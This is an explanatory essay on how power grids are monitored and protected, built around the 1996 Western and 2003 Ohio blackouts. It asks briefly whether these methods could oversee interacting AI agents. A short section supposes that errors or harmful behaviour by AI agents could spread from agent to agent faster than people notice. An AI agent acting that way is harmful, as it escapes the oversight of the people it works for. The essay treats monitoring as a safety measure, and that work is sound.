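# Wide-area monitoring and automatic protection in electric power grids, and whether the model transfers to interacting AI systems

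## How a power grid is kept in balance, watched and protected

An electric power grid connects power stations to customers through high-voltage transmission lines, substations and lower-voltage local lines. Wide-area monitoring measures the state of the grid across a whole region. Automatic protection equipment disconnects lines, generators or customers when conditions cross a set limit. Engineers need both because a fault on a large grid can spread in seconds. Most large blackouts are cascades, in which one element trips (disconnects automatically) and the trip overloads or disturbs the rest of the grid, causing further trips.

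An interconnection is a set of alternating-current grids tied together so that all their generators turn in step. North America has four: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's reliability standards, and its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each interconnection as a single large machine. No single operator runs either of the two largest interconnections. Balancing authorities match supply to demand in their own territories, and reliability coordinators oversee wider regions. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) counted about 140 balancing territories and 18 reliability coordinators in North America.

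### Frequency

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce power at the instant customers use it. If a large generator trips offline, customers keep drawing nearly the same power, and the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors of the remaining generators, which slows the rotors down. The frequency of the alternating current follows rotor speed, so it falls below its normal value (60 cycles per second, or hertz, in North America and 50 in Europe). Surplus generation speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. In *Power Systems for Economists*, Von Meier (2019) pictures the grid as one long rotating shaft that generators push forward and motors drag back.

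The Task Force put the stiffness of the Eastern Interconnection at about 3,200 megawatts (MW) per 0.1 Hz. Losing 1,000 MW, the output of a large nuclear unit, therefore moves the frequency by

0.1 Hz × (1,000 ÷ 3,200) ≈ 0.031 Hz,

from 60 Hz to about 59.97. That figure dates from 2003, and on a smaller interconnection the same loss has a larger effect. On the same arithmetic, which is only rough so far from normal conditions, a fall of half a hertz would take a loss of 16,000 MW.

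A meter in any wall socket on the interconnection would register the change, but at slightly different moments in different places. NERC says the disturbance takes "a handful of seconds" to cross an interconnection. Von Meier plots a case in which readings from Southern California (near the lost generator), Washington State and Alberta differed visibly over the first seconds. After that, the readings converge.

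Several responses then overlap. The inertia of the rotors slows the fall over roughly the first twelve seconds. Governors, which work much like a car's cruise control, feed more steam or water to the generators as the speed drops. With a typical governor setting, a frequency error of 5 per cent, or 3 Hz, would bring a generator to full output, so a fall of 0.3 Hz raises its output by about a tenth of its capacity if it has that much to spare. Motors also slow down and draw less power. These responses stop the fall within about a minute but leave the frequency low. Over the next one to ten minutes, control-room software raises the output of selected power stations until the frequency is back to normal.

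Low frequency means that somebody on the interconnection is short of power, but it does not identify the culprit. Each balancing authority therefore computes an area control error (ACE) from the metered flows across its borders. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is

ACE = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10*B* × (actual − scheduled frequency),

where *B*, a negative number in MW per 0.1 Hz, sets the area's duty to support the frequency. In NERC's worked example an area with *B* = −50 has bought 300 MW and is drawing 310 MW while the frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The result is −10 + 5 = −5 MW. The area is taking 10 MW more than it bought, the slightly high frequency excuses half of that, and it owes the rest.

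### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage differs from place to place, and operators hold it within limits mainly through reactive power. In a simple heater, voltage and current rise and fall together and all the energy flows one way. Motors, transformers and long lines shift the current out of step with the voltage because their electric and magnetic fields store energy and return it twice in every cycle. If *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current and θ is the angle between them, the real power that does work is *P* = *VI* cos θ. The reactive power that swings back and forth is *Q* = *VI* sin θ, measured in volt-amperes reactive.

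Reactive power, like real power, has to balance, but locally. Heavily loaded transmission lines consume a lot of it and can carry it only short distances. A city short of reactive power needs generators or capacitors nearby, because a distant power station can't help much even if it has plenty to spare. If the local supply runs out, the voltage falls, capacitors then deliver less, and the voltage falls further. Engineers call the end of this process voltage collapse. Excessive voltage is also dangerous because it can break down insulation and cause arcs.

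A grid's frequency can therefore be normal while one of its regions is in serious trouble. On 14 August 2003, the Eastern Interconnection's frequency stayed within its normal range until 16:09, about an hour after the line outages that led to the blackout began in Ohio.

### N-1 security

Power divides among all the available paths, with more flowing along those of lower impedance (opposition to alternating current), so operators cannot send it down a line of their choice. When a line trips, its load shifts at once to the remaining lines. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, and it causes a short circuit if it touches a tree.

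The main safeguard is N-1 security, which requires operators to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single element, including the most important generator or line, without overloads, instability or cascading failures. They do this chiefly by changing which generators run and by leaving capacity unused. After a loss, they must work out the new worst case and adjust the grid so that it could survive that too. The Task Force cites a 30-minute limit for this adjustment. Some areas also guard against two simultaneous losses, for instance where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could take out both.

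N-1 assumes that failures happen one at a time, with time to recover between them. This assumption is often false when it matters most. The Task Force warned that several failures in one area are likely to be interdependent. N-1 security also can't be measured directly, so operators have to calculate it from the state of the entire network, including neighbouring grids. Von Meier notes that operators never know their true transfer limits exactly in real time, and that it is not always obvious which failures they should simulate.

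### Oscillations between regions

Generators joined by long lines behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, groups of them speed up and slow down against one another, and power surges back and forth along the lines between them. Each interconnection has a few characteristic patterns of oscillation, called modes. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) oversees reliability in the western grid. Its *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021) describes the most widespread mode there, in which three regions (Alberta, British Columbia with the northern United States, and the southern United States) swing against one another at 0.35 to 0.45 Hz, or once every two to three seconds. A slower mode, in which Alberta swings against the rest of the interconnection, takes three to five seconds per swing.

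Whether a swing matters depends on how fast it dies away. Its size at time *t* is approximately

*x*(*t*) = *A* e^(−ζω*t*) cos(ω*t* + φ),

where *A* is the initial size, ω is 2π times the frequency of the swing, φ is its starting angle and ζ is the damping ratio. Each peak is about e^(−2πζ) times the one before. At a damping ratio of 3 per cent that factor is 0.83, so a swing of 0.25 Hz halves in about 15 seconds. At zero it goes on indefinitely. At minus 3 per cent it doubles in the same 15 seconds, until relays start to disconnect lines. According to Rao, Sanchez-Gasca and Thomas (2018), in *IDtools*, North American reliability coordinators commonly require at least 3 per cent when they set operating limits, which is not a wide margin.

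Heavy transfers over long distances reduce the damping of swings, and so does the loss of a line, which leaves groups of generators less firmly tied together. NERC's *Recommended Oscillation Analysis for Monitoring and Mitigation Reference Document* (2021) calls swings with an outside driver forced oscillations, and gives the example of a generator whose steam valve keeps opening and closing. In January 2019, a forced oscillation in Florida coincided with a natural mode of the Eastern Interconnection and spread throughout it. Operators can respond to a poorly damped natural mode by cutting the transfers that strain it, but for a forced oscillation they need to find the faulty machine and stop it. An operator who mistakes one for the other may lose time on a measure that doesn't remove the cause.

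### Three layers of defence

The fastest layer consists of protective relays, devices that measure conditions at one spot and open a circuit breaker when those conditions cross a limit. They can trip in less than 0.1 second because they don't wait for information from elsewhere. The common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio suggests a fault. However, an overloaded line with depressed voltage can produce the same low ratio without a fault. Engineers judge protection by its dependability (whether it acts when needed) and its security (whether it avoids acting when not needed), and a setting that improves one often worsens the other.

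Automatic schemes above the relays protect an area, acting within fractions of a second to several seconds. Some disconnect customers when frequency or voltage falls too low. Others, called special protection schemes, respond to a condition that engineers have studied in advance by taking a planned action, such as tripping particular generators.

Human operators form the slowest layer, and they see the grid through a stack of software systems. The bottom one, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), typically polls substations every two to six seconds and carries commands back to them. An energy management system (EMS) turns the data into displays and alarms. The alarms are essential because nobody could watch thousands of readings at once. But an absence of alarms is reassuring only if the alarm software is running, and in Ohio on 14 August 2003 it had stalled and nobody in the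 control room knew.

The readings are also incomplete, imperfect and taken at slightly different times. A state estimator corrects for this by finding the set of voltages that best fits the measurements, using a model of the network that includes which lines are in service. It then calculates the flow on every line from those voltages. If the model shows a tripped line as in service, the estimator may find no acceptable fit. Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's result, removes elements from the model one at a time and checks what would overload. Control rooms use this analysis to test N-1 security, so a wrong line status can leave operators without that test. In 2003, the reliability coordinator for the Midwest normally ran its estimator every five minutes.

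Data that arrive every few seconds cannot trace a swing that lasts two or three seconds. Utilities have since added synchrophasors, which are time-stamped measurements taken many times a second. Even with these, people are too slow to handle the worst events, and the Task Force concluded that human intervention cannot stop a cascade once it has begun. Operators can, however, keep the grid in a state where a single failure does not start a cascade.

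### Under-frequency load shedding

When governors cannot make up a large shortfall in generation, the remaining option is to reduce demand. Under-frequency load shedding does this automatically by disconnecting blocks of customers in steps as the frequency drops. It is mainly used when an island, a part of the grid that has broken away from the rest, has too few generators. NERC's continent-wide standard, *PRC-006-5*, requires programmes that can handle a shortfall of up to 25 per cent of an island's load and, in simulations, bring the frequency to rest between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

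For the north-eastern United States and neighbouring parts of Canada, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a regional standard that the US energy regulator approved in 2020, sets these steps for utilities with a peak load of 100 MW or more:

| Step | Frequency threshold | Time to operate | Share of load shed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 6.5–7.5% |
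| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 13.5–14.5% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 20.5–21.5% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5–7.5% | 27.5–28.5% |
| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 10 s | 2–3% | 29.5–31.5% |

For example, an island with 10,000 MW of load and 8,000 MW of generation is 2,000 MW short. Three load-shedding steps of 7 per cent each remove 2,100 MW of load, so the frequency begins to recover even without help from governors and slowing motors. The fifth step is for cases where the frequency has stopped falling but remains below 59.5 Hz.

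The spacing of the steps affects whether each one takes effect before the next begins. Under the standard, engineers test the relays with a frequency that falls by 0.2 Hz per second. At that rate the thresholds are one second apart, and each block of load is disconnected well before the frequency reaches the next threshold. If the frequency fell by 1 Hz per second, the thresholds would be only 0.2 seconds apart, which is less time than a step needs to operate, so later steps would start before earlier ones had taken effect.

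The scheme also depends on other equipment. Generators have to stay connected while customers are disconnected, so the standard limits how early their own under-frequency protection may trip them. Where an older non-nuclear unit cannot comply, someone must arrange to shed extra load to compensate. When a substation loses its supply, the motors connected to it coast down and generate a falling frequency, which could trigger a relay even when the grid has no shortage. Engineers therefore block the relay when the voltage is very low. In Europe, the scheme also has to be coordinated across national borders. *Technical background for LFDD*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls for shedding that is spread evenly geographically and uses the same frequency steps throughout the interconnected system.

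### The question about AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, with little human direction. As people deploy more of them, the agents increasingly act on one another, and they can do so faster than a person can follow. An error or harmful behaviour might then spread from agent to agent before anyone noticed the first instance, much as a trip in one substation can lead to trips in the next state. Grid engineers responded to a similar problem with shared measurements, limits fixed in advance and equipment that automatically disconnects parts of the grid. Could people monitor and limit large groups of interacting AI agents in the same way?

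## Western North America, August 1996: the oscillation that the models missed

On the afternoon of 10 August 1996, a growing oscillation split the Western Interconnection into four islands and cut off about 7.5 million customers. The computer model that engineers used to plan the grid predicts a stable system for the same sequence of events. Recording equipment had picked up signs of trouble several minutes earlier, but nobody in the control rooms had the tools to recognise them. The case is therefore a test of both simulating a failure in advance and detecting its early signs in live measurements.

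### From a sagging line to a split grid

The day was hot, and California was importing large amounts of power from Canada and the Pacific Northwest. Much of it travelled on the California-Oregon Intertie, a group of three 500-kilovolt lines, and on the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line to Los Angeles. Hydroelectric plants on the lower Columbia River, near the northern end of both routes, were producing little because of rules protecting migrating fish. This left less reactive power nearby to hold up the voltage. Two other 500-kilovolt lines were already out of service, and transformer maintenance had weakened the support from a large voltage-control device near Portland.

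At 15:42 the Allston-Keeler line sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Because of the breaker arrangement at Keeler, a second 500-kilovolt line opened with it. The 1,300 MW on Allston-Keeler moved to lines east of the Cascade Mountains and to smaller lines nearby, some of which now carried up to 115 per cent of their thermal rating. The grid ran in this state for more than five minutes. At 15:47:36 one of the overloaded lines sagged into another tree, and a second later the thirteen generators at the McNary plant began to trip one by one. They were heavily loaded from supporting the voltage, which led defective protective relays to disconnect them. The same relays had wrongly tripped McNary generators in a blackout on 2 July. Hauer and Dagle (1999) report in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* that the relays had apparently been due for maintenance or replacement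 for some 18 months.

Power then began to surge along the interconnection about once every four seconds, as generators in Canada and the Northwest swung against those in California and the Southwest in what is called the north-south mode. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the swings on the California-Oregon lines grew from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in some 70 seconds. They doubled six times in about 16 swings, an average damping ratio of roughly minus 4 per cent. At 15:48:52 relays opened these lines because of low voltage and high current, and the cascade spread across the West. An automatic scheme for separating the grid into planned islands was out of service, so the grid broke up along unplanned boundaries.

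Damping had fallen well before the visible swings began. Using archived synchrophasor data, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that it dropped from about 8 per cent to under 4 per cent and then to 2 per cent with the loss of the two lines at 15:42. Venkatasubramanian and Li, in *Analysis of 1996 Western American Electric Blackouts*, had earlier approached the question with a simulation that they had adjusted to match the recordings. For successive states of the grid, they calculated the damping of the north-south mode and the intertie flow at which that damping would reach zero:

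| State of the grid | Damping at about 4,410 MW | Flow at which damping reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Allston-Keeler trip | +3.6% | 4,860 MW |
| After it | +1.2% | 4,570 MW |
| After the line trips near Portland at 15:47 | −0.3% | 4,385 MW |
| After the first McNary trips | −0.9% | 4,300 MW |
| After further McNary trips and the automatic response to them | −1.1% | 4,280 MW |

The two studies disagree about the starting level, but in both, the trips at 15:42 removed most of the remaining damping. The table also shows why a fixed transfer limit gave little protection. Each trip lowered the flow that the grid could carry, so the grid could become unstable without anyone raising the flow. By 15:47 the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, because in the simulation the loss of a single intertie line was enough to start swings that grew.

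Automatic control then made the grid less stable. The loss of the McNary generators had reduced frequency and exports to California, and control-room software responded as designed by raising output at other plants. Most of the extra power came from the upper Columbia, so it had to cross the weakened lines. Venkatasubramanian and Li simulated the event without this response and found a damping ratio of −0.4 per cent. At that rate a swing takes almost two minutes to double, and they argue that operators would have had time to intervene. With the response and only some of the McNary trips included, the ratio fell to −1.6 per cent. The software corrected frequency and scheduled flows but had no measurement of damping.

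### A planning model that showed a stable grid

After the blackout, three engineers who worked on the grid of the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, tried to reproduce it in simulation. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) started the standard western model from the power flows just before the second tree contact and applied the actual sequence of trips. The model used data that individual utilities had supplied to the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), WECC's predecessor.

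The simulated swings died away. The voltage didn't decay as it had in reality, the direct-current line carried constant power instead of joining the oscillation, and the dip in frequency was only 60 per cent as deep as the recorded one. The engineers made five changes before the simulation matched:

- They replaced a simplified model of the Pacific DC Intertie with a detailed one that included its control systems. In the recordings, parts of the line's converters repeatedly reached their control limits as the voltage swung, which made the line's power swing too.
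- They added the automatic generation control that had raised output at three large plants. Studies of this kind normally leave it out because it is slow.
- They removed the governor response of large steam generators throughout the West. The standard model assumed that these units would quickly raise their output when frequency fell, but many could take minutes to do so.
- They represented the voltage controls on the lower Columbia plants, which had reduced the plants' reactive support during the five minutes of low voltage.
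- They changed the customers' loads. The old model treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as a simple function of voltage, while much of the real demand that day came from the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

With only the first four changes, the simulated grid still had more damping than the real one, so the change to the loads was also needed. With all five, the simulated damping was zero at the start, as in the recordings. It was −2.62 per cent after the automatic generation response (against a recorded −2.66) and −6.35 per cent just before the break-up (against −7.62).

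This is a good match, but it doesn't prove that all five corrections were right. Hauer and Dagle point out that engineers at Powertech Labs, a Canadian company, got a similar match with different changes and without the motor loads. The BPA engineers concluded that the direct-current line had helped to destabilise the grid, whereas Powertech found that the line had mattered little and that retuning the stabilising controls on a few generators could have prevented the oscillation. The BPA argument relied partly on small timing differences between recorded signals, and delays in the recording system could be almost as large as those differences. Hauer and Dagle left the question open and recommended checking a model against many disturbances and deliberate tests, because a model fitted to one event may well fail on the next.

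It is more certain that the standard model failed than exactly how to repair it. Even if planners had simulated this unlikely series of trips exactly, their model would have shown the grid surviving. Adding more scenarios can't correct an error that affects all of them. Anyone who uses simulated agents to set limits for groups of AI agents would face the same difficulty.

Western models also exaggerated the risk of a faster oscillation, at 0.7 Hz, between northern California and Arizona, and understated the risk of the slower one between Canada and California. As a result, according to Hauer and Dagle, most of the region's engineers "were looking in the wrong direction" on 10 August. A WSCC working group had found both errors years before and recommended more monitors and regular checks of the models against measurements. The utilities acted slowly, partly because cost-cutting ahead of deregulation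 had reduced the number of staff who understood the problem. Hauer had been closely involved in the earlier work and had an interest in seeing it vindicated, but the mismatch that the BPA engineers found supports him on the technical point.

California's grid operator, which is also a reliability coordinator for much of the West, now periodically runs stability studies on a model of current conditions, including which lines are in service. This reduces one part of the problem, but the studies still depend on shared models of how generators and other equipment behave. In two snapshots from 2 April 2026, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues found damping of 8.6 and 7.6 per cent for the north-south mode, and 7.2 and 6.4 per cent after the simulated loss of two major lines.

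### Signs in the recordings

Live measurements contained better information than the planning model. On the morning of 10 August, a routine test pulse showed the north-south mode with a damping ratio of 8.4 per cent. Hauer and Dagle calculate that damping fell to 3.7 per cent when another 500-kilovolt line tripped at 14:52, below the 4 per cent they treat as a danger level. The mode's frequency also dropped and then recovered, so this may have been a near miss. After the Allston-Keeler trip, damping was 3.5 per cent, and this time the frequency kept falling, from 0.264 Hz to 0.252 Hz three minutes later. The pattern of small, everyday fluctuations on the intertie changed at the same moment. BPA's operators also noticed that voltage moved more than usual when they switched equipment that supplies or absorbs reactive power.

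Hauer and Dagle conclude that better tools might have given operators about six minutes' warning before the final sequence began, enough time to make emergency cuts to transfers. The measurements were already reaching BPA's control centre, but the software for extracting damping from them was only a prototype that nobody had installed there. Other utilities had similar data in local monitors but kept little of it. Even an operator who had spotted the ringing on a chart would have had trouble acting on it, because the visible signs were too vague to justify emergency cuts under the policies of the time and there was no procedure for responding to them.

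### Why fluctuations grow as stability is lost

Estimating damping requires an analyst to know roughly which oscillation to look for. Some researchers have tried a more general approach that needs no model of the network. They check whether a system is recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances, as many systems do when they approach instability. The approach is also attractive for groups of AI agents, because nobody has equations for them as reliable as those for a generator.

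Let *x* be the small deviation of some measurement from its normal value. The system pulls *x* back to zero at a recovery rate λ, while random events, such as customers switching appliances on and off, keep disturbing it:

d*x*/d*t* = −λ*x* + σξ(*t*),

where ξ is random noise with no memory and σ is its strength. The effect of a single disturbance shrinks as e^(−λ*t*). The deviation at any moment is the sum of what remains of all earlier disturbances, and because these are independent, their variances add up:

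Var(*x*) = σ² ∫₀^∞ e^(−2λ*s*) d*s* = σ²/(2λ).

After an interval Δ*t*, the deviation equals e^(−λΔ*t*) times its old value plus the effect of new disturbances, which are uncorrelated with the old value. The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between the measurement now and the same measurement Δ*t* later, is therefore e^(−λΔ*t*).

Variance and autocorrelation both rise as λ falls towards zero. If λ drops from 1 to 0.25 per second, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation over one second goes from 0.37 to 0.78. Variance alone can mislead, because it also rises when the disturbances get stronger. The autocorrelation in this simple system doesn't depend on σ, which is a reason to watch both.

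A swing between regions requires a slightly more complex equation. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) covers the case of a damped oscillator driven by noise. If the oscillation frequency stays the same, the variance is proportional to 1/ζ, where ζ is the damping ratio, and the correlation between values one full swing apart is about e^(−2πζ). A fall in damping from 8 to 2 per cent, as on 10 August, would quadruple the variance and raise that correlation from 0.60 to 0.88.

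### The test on the 1996 data

Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, looked for these signs in about ten minutes of BPA frequency measurements that ended when the grid split. They had to scan the data from printed charts. They removed slow trends, then calculated the variance and the autocorrelation between successive samples in a moving two-minute window. They tested whether each was rising steadily, and both rose significantly in each of the last four minutes.

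To turn the signs into a forecast, they simulated a small grid with three generators and nine buses (connection points) under steadily growing load. They used 100 runs to fit a formula for the time left before collapse, and it worked well on 20 others, especially close to collapse. Applied to the 1996 recording, the formula would have predicted the blackout at about 15:46, three minutes before the separation. That was less than two minutes before the second tree contact and about four minutes after the drop in damping that Hauer and Dagle found. An operator with a prepared response might have been able to use the warning.

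The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single blackout. The paper doesn't report how often the formula would raise a false alarm on ordinary days, and its authors say utilities would have to calibrate any alarm on their own historical data. They also warn that abrupt jumps in the data, such as those from line trips, can bias the statistics. And for roughly the last 75 seconds the grid was already breaking down, so rising variance in that period hardly counts as advance warning.

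Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba (2013), in *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements*, simulated a three-bus grid approaching the kind of instability seen in 1996. They judged the variance of the voltage at the load bus to be the only reliable early sign that operators could measure. The autocorrelation of the voltages rose clearly only very near the limit, and the variance of the generators' speeds was of little use until then. This fits poorly with the 1996 test, which found both signs, variance and autocorrelation, in frequency data. It suggests that engineers would have to establish which measurements give early warning on each grid.

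### Failures that give no such warning

The derivation assumes that a system drifts slowly towards instability while small disturbances show how quickly it recovers. A sudden large change can carry it past the limit without any drift. This happened in the same grid on 2 July 1996, when a line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming short-circuited and a faulty relay tripped the line beside it. Venkatasubramanian and Li measured the spare reactive power at two critical points in Idaho. Each had 145 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) before the event and would still have had 110 after the loss of one line. After the loss of both lines and the planned automatic response, each was 70 Mvar short. In their more detailed simulation, the grid could have survived even this, and it became unable to recover about 20 seconds later, when three small generators tripped. Either way, the grid split within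 30 seconds of the first fault, too fast for a statistic that needs two minutes of data.

The north-south mode was also poorly damped on 2 July, so a monitor might have raised an alarm that day, but the alarm would have been about the wrong problem. When Venkatasubramanian and Li increased the mode's damping to a good level in their simulation, the voltage in Idaho still collapsed.

Strong random disturbances can also destabilize a system that still recovers adequately from small ones. For 10 August, Venkatasubramanian and Li found a narrow range of intertie flows, from 4,525 to 4,570 MW, in which small swings would die out but a large enough disturbance would set off a lasting oscillation. Statistics based on small fluctuations describe only the system's response to small swings.

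Hidden defects in protection equipment are even harder to detect from the grid's fluctuations. The recovery rate depends on the equipment connected and operating at the time, and a faulty relay does not affect it until the relay acts. No analysis of the fluctuations before 15:47 on 10 August could have shown that the relays at McNary were about to disconnect thirteen generators.

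## Ohio, 14 August 2003: the alarm system that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. It grew out of line trips in northern Ohio spread over an hour, which gave operators enough time to have stopped it. Two monitoring systems that should have warned them had failed separately. One belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and the other to MISO, the reliability coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy and much of the Midwest. FirstEnergy's failure did more damage, because for almost an hour and a half its operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

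The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon from computer records, taped telephone calls and interviews:

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator gives an unusable result |
| 13:07 | | MISO's tools work again, but only when an analyst runs them by hand |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generator near Cleveland, trips | |
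| 14:02 | Stuart-Atlanta line trips in southern Ohio | |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin line trips | |
| 15:08 | | FirstEnergy's computer staff restart the main server; the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper line trips | |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton line trips | MISO's contingency analysis works again |
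| 15:42 | | A FirstEnergy operator tells computer staff that something is wrong |
| 16:05 | Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins | |

### MISO's state estimator

Twice that afternoon, MISO's state estimator failed because its model listed the wrong lines as in service. The failure at 12:15 was caused by an out-of-service line belonging to the utility Cinergy. Nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have reported the outage to the estimator. An analyst corrected the model by hand and had good results by 13:07. He had switched off the estimator's automatic trigger while he worked on the problem, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

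Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but when they restored the trigger the estimator failed again, because MISO's model still showed the Stuart-Atlanta line in service. The line, in the territory of the neighbouring reliability coordinator, PJM, had tripped on a tree at 14:02. MISO's staff checked a shared industry database of outages, but the line's owner had not posted this one. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that the line was the problem, and a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to make the incorrect model work until about 15:29, when the operator telephoned PJM. The trip had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and contributed to the blackout only because it kept MISO's estimator from working.

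MISO had a second tool, which estimated the loading of selected groups of lines, but it took its list of outages from the same shared database. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, finished in July 2004, found that with current data the tool would have shown by 15:10 that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another major line, 22 minutes before Hanna-Juniper tripped. MISO also received the breaker signals from FirstEnergy's first line trip, but its operators would have had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and they did not find out about the trip until that evening.

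The Task Force adds that MISO considered its estimator and contingency analysis still under development. From 14:40, MISO's staff at least knew that the estimator wasn't working and were trying to repair it.

### How FirstEnergy's alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's energy management system was an XA/21, made by GE and installed in 1995. Its alarm program checked incoming data for tripped equipment and readings outside their limits. It then alerted operators with sounds and on-screen messages and printed a log.

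GE's engineers needed about eight weeks to work out why the program had stopped. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* that the fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. A coding error let both processes write to a shared data structure at once, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

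For example, corrupted data can do this in a list where each entry contains the address of the next. If two processes rearrange the entries at the same moment, one entry may end up pointing back to an earlier one, and a program reading the list will then loop forever. In the XA/21, the opportunity for the error lasted only milliseconds. The engineers reproduced it by inserting delays into the software while feeding it alarms.

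The program was still running, but it never finished processing one alarm. New data piled up until it overflowed the program's input buffers, the memory that holds data waiting to be processed. Between 14:20 and 14:25, some of the system's remote terminals in substations stopped working, apparently because data for them was also piling up. At 14:41 the main server failed. The Task Force attributes this to the stalled alarm program, the backlog for the terminals, or both.

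FirstEnergy kept a spare server for such a failure, and the software moved to it automatically. The spare could protect against a hardware fault, but this fault was in the program, which was still stalled when it moved across. The backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, the operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took as long as 59 seconds to refresh. The automatic control of power stations also stopped, though the Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout.

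Each server failure automatically paged the computer support staff, who did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they finished a warm reboot, which restarts a single server. The start-up diagnostics correctly showed that all the expected processes were running, but one of them, the alarm program, was not producing alarms. The staff believed they had solved the problem and did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

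After 15:42, support staff discussed a cold reboot with the operators, which would have meant shutting down and restarting every computer in the system. By then the operators considered the grid too precarious to do without the functions they still had. A cold reboot early the next morning cleared the fault.

### Detecting a silent failure

The system could have been set up to warn of a failure in its own alarm program, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning. The lack of alarms was itself a clue. According to NERC, operators would normally have expected scores of routine alarms during the 90 minutes or so before they became suspicious. If that means 40, and if they arrive independently of one another, the chance that a given stretch of *t* minutes contains none is

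e^(−40*t*/90),

or about 1 per cent for ten minutes and 0.1 per cent for fifteen. A timer that reported any silence of 15 minutes would have gone off at about 14:30, some 35 minutes before Harding-Chamberlin tripped. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, so a simple timer would sometimes go off without cause. A more direct test is to send a dummy alarm through the program every minute or so and check that it comes out at the other end. Such a test would also have exposed the frozen program after the 15:08 restart.

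If a monitor for AI agents reported only problems, its silence would be just as ambiguous and would need a similar test.

### Three lines trip on trees

Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines tripped within 36 minutes, each loaded below its emergency rating. Harding-Chamberlin was at 44 per cent of its rating, Hanna-Juniper at 88 per cent and Star-South Canton at 93 per cent. Each line touched a tree that had grown into the space the company was supposed to keep clear. The ratings were somewhat too high for that afternoon, because FirstEnergy had assumed more cooling wind than there was around Akron. Even so, the Task Force concluded that the trees had been too tall, not that the lines had sagged too far. A line at 44 per cent of its rating would not sag excessively even in still air.

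FirstEnergy cleared vegetation along each line's route every five years, which was normal for the industry. A clearing crew working three spans away saw the Hanna-Juniper line hit a tree.

The trees also made it wrong to assume that lines fail independently. Over the previous two and a half years, Hanna-Juniper had suffered six sustained outages and the other two lines none. If each line had failed at random at Hanna-Juniper's rate of 2.4 times a year, the chance of a particular line failing within a given 36 minutes would have been about 1 in 6,000. The chance of both other lines failing within 36 minutes of the first would have been about 1 in 37 million. Neglected trees made this much more likely, because they threatened all three lines in the same hot, still weather, and each trip pushed more current through the remaining lines.

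The grid met the N-1 rule until the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05. It then violated the rule, because losing either the Hanna-Juniper line or the Perry nuclear unit would have pushed other lines above their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but the next line tripped after 26. Operators who knew about the first trip and followed the rule could still have been making adjustments when the second line failed.

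The loss of Hanna-Juniper raised the load on Star-South Canton from 82 to 120 per cent of its normal rating, still below its emergency rating. As the major lines failed, their power shifted to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines beneath them. At 15:39 these began to sag into objects below and trip, eventually cutting off about 600 MW of customer load around Akron. Meanwhile the load on Sammis-Star, the last major route into Cleveland from the south, kept rising.

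### The warnings that operators discounted

The first outside warning came at 14:32 from American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility that owned the other end of the Star-South Canton line. The line had tripped at 14:27 after touching a tree, then reconnected automatically. AEP asked what FirstEnergy had seen, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. FirstEnergy's staff discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from a relay at the substation. The operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Because FirstEnergy had no alarm, AEP's staff decided a minute later to treat their own correct records as a "fluke".

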